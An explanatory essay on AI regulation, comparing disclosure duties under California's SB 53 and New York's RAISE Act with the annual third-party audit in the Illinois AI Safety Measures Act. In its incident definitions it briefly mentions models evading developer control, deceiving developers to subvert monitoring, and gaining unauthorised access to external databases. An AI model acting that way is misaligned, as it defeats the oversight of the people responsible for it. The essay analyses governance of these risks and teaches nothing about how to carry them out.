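# Third-party audits in AI regulation: from documented to demonstrated risk management

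## What it means to document a safety process and to demonstrate it

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks an organisation against stated criteria and issues a written conclusion. Listed companies have long bought such audits of their accounts, and cloud providers buy them for their data security. Developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly been subject to a lighter rule, the disclosure duty, which legally requires them to document and publish how they manage risk but includes no outside check. California adopted this duty for the largest developers in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow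 California's law closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of July 2026 (the Illinois Act) keeps the disclosure duty and adds a yearly audit.

All three state laws cover the same models and dangers in nearly identical words. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or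 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

In a July 2026 analysis of the Illinois Act, the law firm Cooley interprets the new audit as part of a broader shift in regulation. Lawmakers have until now required companies to document how they manage AI risk, and Cooley sees them beginning to require companies to demonstrate that "those processes are actually operating as intended". Cooley says only that the Act "may represent the next phase of AI regulation", and it has a commercial interest in the forecast because it advises companies on audits of this kind. California's SB 53 is evidence against a steady shift. A 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law contains no such requirement.

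Cooley discusses the Illinois Act alongside two older or broader audit regimes. The Illinois Act requires every large frontier developer (one whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year) to hire an independent auditor annually from 2028. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits at their own expense at least once a year. The South Carolina General Assembly's *South Carolina Social Media Regulation Act* (2026) created the state's design code for online services that minors use (the South Carolina code), which requires those services to issue a yearly public report prepared by an independent auditor.

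### One rule, five grades of evidence

How much a company has to demonstrate depends on what evidence a law requires. Suppose a developer has a rule that no team may use a new model widely inside the company until the safety staff have tested it for dangerous capabilities. Real developers face something similar, since all three state laws require large developers to describe how they review risk assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even a model no customer uses can cause harm.

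If the developer publishes this rule, readers learn that the company has committed to it, and critics can hold the company to that. But readers can't tell from the policy whether the company tested every model last year or none.

An internal record is better evidence because it describes events. The company might keep a dated test report for each model, and its access system might log who opened the model to staff and when. Faking all of these records consistently takes work. But the company writes the records, stores them and decides who sees them, and gaps are hard to spot from the records alone. For example, a reader given ten test reports might not realize that staff were using eleven models.

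The company may then state publicly that it followed the rule all year. This statement gives the reader less than the records do, since it offers a conclusion without evidence, but it exposes the company to legal liability. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act all forbid a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its frontier AI framework, meaning its published protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly and reasonably relied on incomplete records would probably not be liable.

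An outside auditor can start with the IT department instead of the folder, asking for a list of every model that staff could widely use during the year and comparing the date of wide access with the date of each test. The list might have eleven models, of which nine were tested on time, one was tested four days late and one was never tested. Someone who read only the policy and the public statement could not have found this out. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not close this gap, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They write that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor can see such material under a duty of confidence and publish only the conclusion.

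Even if all eleven reports were on time, the tests they describe could be poor. The testers might have asked a model for help with a pathogen in only one phrasing and stopped when it refused. To catch that, an outsider has to repeat the test or run a better one. The European Commission's rules for DSA audits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), provide for such testing of algorithms. An auditor may, for example, independently reproduce a platform's accuracy figures.

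A repeated test can't replace a check of the records, though. It can establish in December that a model is unable to help with a pathogen, but not that anyone at the company knew this in March, when staff got access. A developer that skipped the test and was lucky would pass. Both kinds of evidence are therefore needed to know whether the company follows its rule and whether its tests are any good. A developer with either kind has begun to demonstrate its process in Cooley's sense, while one with only a policy, its own records and its own word has just documented it.

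### Design and operation

Auditors would call the invented rule a control, which is a procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure. The European Commission's regulation similarly defines an internal control as any measure that a company designs, implements and maintains to monitor and ensure its compliance. A control can fail because it was a bad idea or because nobody carried it out, and auditors check for each separately.

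Design adequacy means that a control would achieve its purpose if followed. *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit* (O'Reilly edition), a US auditing standard, says a design deficiency exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if it operated as designed. The invented rule may well have this flaw. It requires a test but gives nobody the authority to hold back a model if the results are bad. Staff could follow the rule exactly, learn that the model can plan a cyberattack, and still open access on schedule. The word "widely" is another weakness. If the company takes it to mean more than a thousand employees, nine hundred researchers can work with an untested model without breaking the rule.

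Operating effectiveness is whether staff carried out the control as designed over a period. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives an example from government finance. A purchasing process requires two people to authorise any large payment, which is a sound design, but the second authorisation does not happen. The equivalent at the AI developer is the test report that arrived four days late.

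Buyers of software services already deal with this distinction in a security report called SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls). A cloud host or payroll processor hires an accounting firm to examine its controls and shows the report to customers. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the report covers whether the company described its system accurately, whether the design of its controls fits its commitments and, only in a Type 2 examination, whether the controls operated effectively. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* explains that a Type 1 report looks at design and implementation, and that a Type 2 report adds random sampling across a defined period.

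The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a typical Type 2 test. The auditor takes a sample of the employees who left during the period and checks the company's ticketing system to confirm that each person's access was revoked and the revocation documented. The report details such tests and their results. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it also contains both the company's claim about its controls and the accountant's opinion on them, so a customer can compare the two. Financial auditing has a parallel in *AS 2201* (2007), which governs audits of management's own assessment of its controls over financial reporting. The standard comes from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

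In a Type 1 examination of the invented rule in June, the auditor would read the rule, try the access system and check that it refuses to open a model to all staff without a sign-off from the testers. The developer could pass and still break the rule in July if an engineer with administrator rights bypassed the system. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor would go through the eleven models. Cooley's phrase "operating as intended" describes Type 2 evidence. A law that brought in outside auditors but had them look only at policies and design would not provide that evidence.

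The comparison with SOC 2 is limited. A large company may have hundreds of leavers a year, and the auditor's question about each one has a yes-or-no answer. An AI developer puts few models into wide use, so an auditor may be able to examine every one, but must judge in each case whether the testers tried hard enough. That judgment requires expertise in AI, and sampling does not help with it.

### How sure the auditor has to be

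No auditor checks everything, so every conclusion has some chance of being wrong. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants, publishes the main international standard for audits of anything other than historical accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard calls this chance engagement risk, the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially misstated. It recognises two strengths of conclusion.

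For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company complied with its rule". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement, usually in a sentence such as "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the company did not comply". A hurried reader could think the two sentences mean the same thing. The IAASB still requires limited assurance to raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". DSA audits must reach reasonable assurance, which the European Commission's regulation defines as "high but not absolute".

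The stronger conclusion requires a larger sample. Suppose a company failed to revoke access for 5% of a large number of departing employees. The chance that a random sample of 25 contains none of those cases is 0.95^25, or about 28%, and the auditor would then see a clean record. With a sample of 60, the chance drops to about 5%. The international standard prescribes no sample size for either level and leaves the choice to professional judgment, but a smaller sample is still more likely to miss failures. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale for AI. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the organisation under audit.

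Both levels describe how strong the conclusion is, while the criteria determine what it covers. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a developer tested its models before wide use without giving reasonable assurance that the models are safe. If the testing rule was badly designed and the criteria asked only whether staff followed it, a developer could receive the stronger opinion and still be dangerous.

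### Audits and their neighbours

In AI development, an evaluation usually means a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, and they reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit may use both. Outside evaluations can be valuable without being audits. Brundage and colleagues credit pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Such tests provide information about a model, but by themselves they don't show whether the developer followed its own procedures.

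Not every paid outsider is an auditor. The IAASB excludes consulting from its definition of assurance work. An assurance engagement must end in a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the matter being examined, whereas a consultant's advice is for the client.

Internal audit does similar work, but the IAASB describes it as a function of the organisation itself, which evaluates and improves governance, risk management and controls. Internal auditors may know the systems better than external auditors do, and they can check all year round. But they work for the company they assess, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries.

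Certification results in a certificate, usually valid for a fixed term, that a product or organisation meets a standard. It is often based on an audit and may be required to enter a market. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law works in roughly this way, since high-risk systems must undergo conformity assessment before deployment. An audit report, by contrast, can record that a company complied with most requirements, describe where it fell short and recommend fixes.

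A regulator inspects a company under public authority, so it does not need a contract with the company and can enforce the law after the inspection. An auditor works under an agreement with the company it audits and can only report. The European Commission's regulation treats independent audits as "one among several sources of information" for supervisors, so a regulator need not agree with a favourable audit opinion.

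## What the disclosure laws require and what they leave unchecked

Frontier AI systems may look quite different by the time rules written for them take effect. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), calls the resulting problem an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report defends SB 53 as a way to act early without guessing which policies will work. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Legislators can use that evidence to write better rules later.

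The argument is strong. If California had written a particular biology test into law in 2024, developers might still be running it just to comply, long after it had stopped being a useful test of the leading models, and the legislature would have learned little about the alternatives. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

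But disclosure produces useful evidence only if it is accurate and reasonably complete. The slogan "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. Singer and colleagues expect government bodies to do the verifying, though they accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. One of them has since taken a job at Anthropic, and another at the state agency that receives reports under SB 53.

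### What developers write, publish and report

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish. The text reproduced by AGORA lists ten topics the framework must address. Several concern risk assessment: how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it reviews both before a release. Others concern how the organisation operates, such as how it secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run the model), responds to incidents and makes sure that staff follow the framework. The developer must also cover dangers from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight.

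The law specifies which topics developers must address but not what they must say about them. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a late hearing on the bill, describes it as "very light-touch". According to the analysis, the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. For example, one of the ten topics is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, which a developer could apparently cover by writing "we rarely use them".

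Developers must review their framework every year, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, so a developer can lawfully weaken a rule it finds inconvenient as long as it publicly explains the change.

Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the required contents are basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card, which many already publish alongside a model. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national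 security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

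The final text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats SB 53's ten topics and transparency report nearly word for word, but adds a requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail". Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the amendment that replaced its text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the date still shown in late October in Public.Law's copy of the codified transparency section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026).

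| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
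| Incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Regulator can add reporting duties | No | Yes |

The last row could matter most in the long run, because New York's regulator can ask for more without a new statute. New York also charges large developers for the office's running costs.

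### The checks inside the laws

Both states make the framework, once voluntary, legally binding. If a large developer breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. Before these laws, a company that ignored its published safety policy mainly risked damage to its reputation.

The attorney general can bring such a case, though, only after finding out about the breach. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their documents for five years, but no clause entitles the attorney general to see them on request. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had such a clause. The attorney general has general investigative powers but needs some reason to use them. In the earlier example, a company gave staff access to eleven models but tested only ten. The documents that SB 53 requires might not reveal the missing test. *Why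 SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), predicts that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases.

The duty also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because vague rules are harder to break. A court can tell when a company has broken the rule "we test every model for biological risk before more than 100 employees can use it", but a company would struggle to break the rule "we consider biological risk at appropriate points in development". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed, addressed this by requiring safety protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. It also required developers to record their tests in enough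 detail for outsiders to repeat them. SB 53 dropped the audit and both of these requirements, which would have made audits easier.

Unlike the framework duty, the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to developers below the $500 million revenue line. The penalty clause, however, names only large developers. The ban also covers only statements that a developer makes, and neither state asks a developer to certify each year that it followed its framework. SB 1047 would have required an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, with an account of how that person had checked. SB 53 comes close by requiring a developer to summarise the steps it took for each new model, but the developer can do this without claiming that it took every step it should have.

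Incident reports are the part of the system that most resembles outside evidence, because events can force a company to disclose something it would rather not. Both laws treat four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a developer's loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

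These definitions left it unclear whether SB 53 required a report of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The law has no general category for serious security incidents. Singer and colleagues write that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If a model gets into another organisation's systems without permission and nobody is hurt, the developer has to report the intrusion only if it amounts to the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, which would take something on the scale of a billion dollars in damage, or if the model deceived the developer in the way described. An intrusion during a safety test would also raise the question of what the test was designed to elicit.

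The legislature chose this narrow scope. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late changes to SB 53 limited some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". SB 1047 would have required a developer to report, within 72 hours, a model that acted on its own in a way nobody had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Leaving out most near misses is odd for a law meant to gather evidence while little is known, because regulators can learn about dangers from near misses without anyone being harmed.

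The public will see even less. The Office of Emergency Services is to publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but they will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

Whistleblower protection is the check in SB 53 most likely to expose a test that a developer claimed but never ran. An employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the developer has broken the law, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports each quarter with directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing.

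The protection covers a fairly small group. The legislature removed contractors late in the process, and an engineer who merely notices in an access log that staff are using an untested model may fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower statute still protects employees who report violations of law. New York has no equivalent section. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, explained that state labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in question, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

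### Whether developers do what they publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) used public material to score 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. The average company earned just over half of the available points. On the commitment to secure model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure what companies disclosed, an outsider can't tell whether a zero reflects weak security or good security that the company did not disclose.

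*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They are evidence about design adequacy, and a company that followed a low-scoring framework to the letter would not violate SB 53.

In February 2026, the law's second month, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods and that this model had not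 been shown to do so. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Disclosure helped the group make its case, because OpenAI had published both the framework and a system card for the model. But the dispute was about the meaning of a sentence, and each side could defend its reading. Outsiders would have found it even harder to challenge OpenAI's judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because that judgment depended on tests the company had designed and run. No large body of evidence yet shows how often developers break their frameworks, but this is little reassurance because public documents are poorly suited to revealing violations.

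### What Europe asks of an outside assessor

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55 the provider must evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider carries out these assessments itself. The European Commission can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it suspects a systemic risk or lacks the information to judge compliance. SB 53 gives no Californian agency a comparable power.

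Most leading developers have chosen to show compliance through the Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it. The Code's safety chapter goes further than the Act, because signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff. A provider can skip the external evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the provider searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception accounts for the small number of qualified evaluators, but it also makes the commitment depend on how hard a company looks for them.

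These outsiders evaluate the model, but the company itself checks whether it followed its own framework. It must do so at least once a year, record any lapses and send the result to the Commission's AI Office. No American state with a pure disclosure law requires companies to send the regulator such a self-assessment. The Code is also stricter than SB 53 about incidents. Signatories are to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with their model within five days, whether or not anyone was injured.

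The AI Act's "high-risk" rules apply to a different group of systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, declares that they conform, and attaches the CE mark. Biometric systems need assessment by an independent "notified body" if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

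The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Europe's conformity assessments therefore can't yet provide evidence about how well self-assessment works for AI.

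### The audits that legislators drafted and dropped

American legislators considered requiring outside audits three times before Illinois acted. California's SB 1047 had the most developed version. It would have required each covered developer, from January 1, 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill's safety duties. The auditor's report would have assessed the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. It would also have listed any instances of noncompliance and recommended improvements. The auditor would have seen unredacted material. The developer would have published a redacted report and given the attorney general the full one on request.

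The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks of mass casualties and comparable harms. This would have been hard to audit because no accepted test exists for whether a company has taken such care.

None of this seems to have decided the bill's fate. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, never mentions the audit, though Lawfare lists audits among the bill's main features, alongside shutdown mechanisms and liability for catastrophic harm. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

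Newsom then convened the working group whose report gave California its slogan, and the group supported outside checks. "Transparency alone is insufficient", it wrote, in a passage that ARI quotes. The group cited the tobacco industry, which had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and concluded that independent verification was necessary to validate companies' claims.

SB 53 was meant to carry out the report's recommendations, but amendments removed the audit planned for 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and lists the audit first among the omissions. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the time of the hearing, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill,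 and the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The committee's summary does not explain what was wrong with an audit four years away, so the record is clearer evidence of a political concession than of an argument against the audit.

In New York, Bores introduced the RAISE Act with a memo that asked developers to do four things: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, refrain from firing employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Auditors would have verified compliance, and the attorney general would have received a report each year. The legislature removed the third-party review and the employee protection before it passed the bill in June 2025, the same month that California's working group recommended third-party assessment. MultiState, a government relations firm, reports that the audit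 had raised concerns about its cost to developers and its effectiveness.

The governor's office then cut the bill further. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported in December that Hochul had proposed replacing the entire text with language nearly identical to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise that followed. Bores kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lost a rule against releasing any model that its developer had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

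The objection about cost looks weak for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, although a small developer could fairly have raised it against a broader bill. The doubt about effectiveness is more serious, because in 2025 no one had audited a developer's compliance with a frontier AI framework under a legal mandate, few people had the skills to do it, and the frameworks were often too imprecise to audit against. An audit might have produced a clean opinion that meant little. But that is also a reason to make the frameworks more precise, and the legislators who dropped the audits did little to require precision beyond New York's words "in detail".

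Disclosure has since become the common core of state law, and DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, sees the three state statutes as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency. On May 15, 2026, before New York's RAISE Act had taken effect, Senator Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill to restore outside verification. A third party would report every year on whether the developer had complied with its framework and whether its redactions were lawful. The report would also compare the developer's public statements about risk with the third party's findings and identify any parts of the framework that were too unclear to assess.

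## The annual audit required by Illinois

Illinois senators took up an audit requirement in the same week that Gounardes introduced his New York bill, and both chambers of the Illinois legislature had passed it by the end of the month. The requirement is a single clause, section 10(d) of the Illinois Act, in the section on frontier AI frameworks. No developer has to hire an auditor under it before 2028, so for now its wording is the best guide to what such an audit will involve.

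The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start in 2028, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, mistakenly gives January 1, 2028 as the date for the whole law. A sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to put transparency reports in 2028 too, but the clause on those reports has no date of its own, so it takes effect with the rest of the Act. New York requires no audits, although Dougherty writes that it requires one when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law.

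### What the auditor measures

Each year a large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". "This Section" is section 10, which covers the framework and its yearly review, the transparency reports, the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, the ban on false statements and the rules on redaction.

Several law firms describe the audit differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both extend it to all of the developer's obligations under the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations", which sounds like an evaluation of the models themselves. DLA Piper's *The Artificial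 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is closer to the Act's text, since it confines the audit to the section on frameworks.

Because of this narrower scope, the auditor need not check whether the developer reports critical safety incidents to the state (section 15) or complies with the whistleblower protections (section 20). A developer could therefore hide an incident from the state and still receive a good audit report. This gap is partly offset by the requirement that every framework describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises in its framework to report them to the authorities, the auditor can hold it to that promise. Oddly, section 17 lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime only if that regime's audits do cover incident reporting.

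The auditor will mostly check commitments that the developer wrote. Section 10 tells a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. On a natural reading, implementing a framework means putting the necessary people and systems in place, and complying with it means following it each time. Because the audit covers compliance with section 10, the auditor has to check each promise in the framework. California's SB 53 uses the same verbs but doesn't require an audit.

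No statute contains the rule from the earlier example, that staff must test each new model before its wide internal use. But once the company publishes this rule in its framework, Illinois law requires the company to follow it, and the auditor has to check whether it did. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* warns developers that the attorney general can seek penalties if their practices diverge from their published commitments.

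The developer may also change its framework during the year. If it drops the testing rule in June and publishes its reasons within 30 days, the auditor presumably has to apply the rule to models from the spring but not the autumn. The Act does not address this, but it would make little sense to find a company in breach of a rule it had already lawfully withdrawn.

Supporters of the Act acknowledge a weakness in auditing a developer against its own promises. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company might promise to do four things, do all four, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. He wants outsiders to assess the risks and judge whether a model is ready for release.

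Vague promises are hard to break, and they also give the auditor almost nothing to test. Two earlier Illinois bills would have required the auditor to list every passage too unclear to check. The Act has no such requirement. It provides for recommendations only on deviations, which are hard to find when the framework is vague. An auditor could still criticise loose wording when assessing the company's internal controls, but is not required to.

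Some of the criteria in section 10 do not depend on the framework. The auditor has to consider whether the developer made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could mean reading blog posts and testimony as well as formal reports. Another criterion concerns the quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments. The state receives only the summaries, but the auditor can compare them with the assessments themselves. If the developer reports that a model posed "limited" risk inside the company, the auditor can check whether the testers agreed.

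### Hiring and access

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Qualification depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer whose group revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin on April 1, 2029.

The clause requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it does not set a deadline for the audit or define the period it covers. These gaps matter most in the first year. An auditor who started in January 2028 could review the transparency reports and public statements of 2027, but Illinois's framework requirement would have applied to the developer for only a few weeks, too short a time to show whether the framework's controls work in practice. A developer might reasonably hire an auditor in 2028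 to cover that whole year and receive the report in 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies run a trial audit beforehand to find problems.

The developer chooses the auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

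The Act does not define a financial interest. Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The Act also sets no cooling-off period between consulting and auditing, so apart from the word "independent", nothing clearly stops a firm from helping to write a framework and auditing it a few months later. Developers do not have to change auditors after a number of years either. The EU's DSA restricts both auditing soon after consulting and keeping the same auditor for long periods. Illinois relies partly on disclosure, since the audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

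Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act does not specify which ones. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the standards for auditing financial statements, which were not designed for checking whether a company tested if its model could help with pathogens.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. In the example, the developer would have to produce the access logs and test reports, because the auditor could not check whether it followed the testing rule without them. The clause does not mention staff interviews or new tests on a model. An auditor who wants either would have to argue that "materials" covers it or get it into the contract before starting.

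In return, the developer may impose security protocols. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of papers. These restrictions are justified because a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen, or a description of how the company guards its model weights, could be dangerous if an auditor's laptop were stolen.

But the restrictions could also weaken the audit. An auditor can match eleven access dates with eleven test dates on one sheet of paper, but comparing several hundred pages of test results with the company's summary is much harder without notes. A second auditor can't retrace a colleague's reasoning if the colleague wasn't allowed to keep a record. The legislature evidently expected auditors to keep some papers, because the Act exempts their notes and work papers from public-records requests if the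 state ever receives them. The Act has no provision for a security protocol that makes the audit impossible. The auditor could refuse to sign the report, or could describe the restriction in its account of the audit's methods, where readers would see it unless the developer redacted it.

### The seven parts of the report

The auditor's report must contain:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
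2. any "material deviations", with an explanation of each and the reasons for it, and any recommendations for better policies and processes;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real power;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
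6. the methods of the audit and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The first item covers past conduct, which an auditor can't judge from the framework alone, so the Act requires something closer to a Type 2 examination than a document review.

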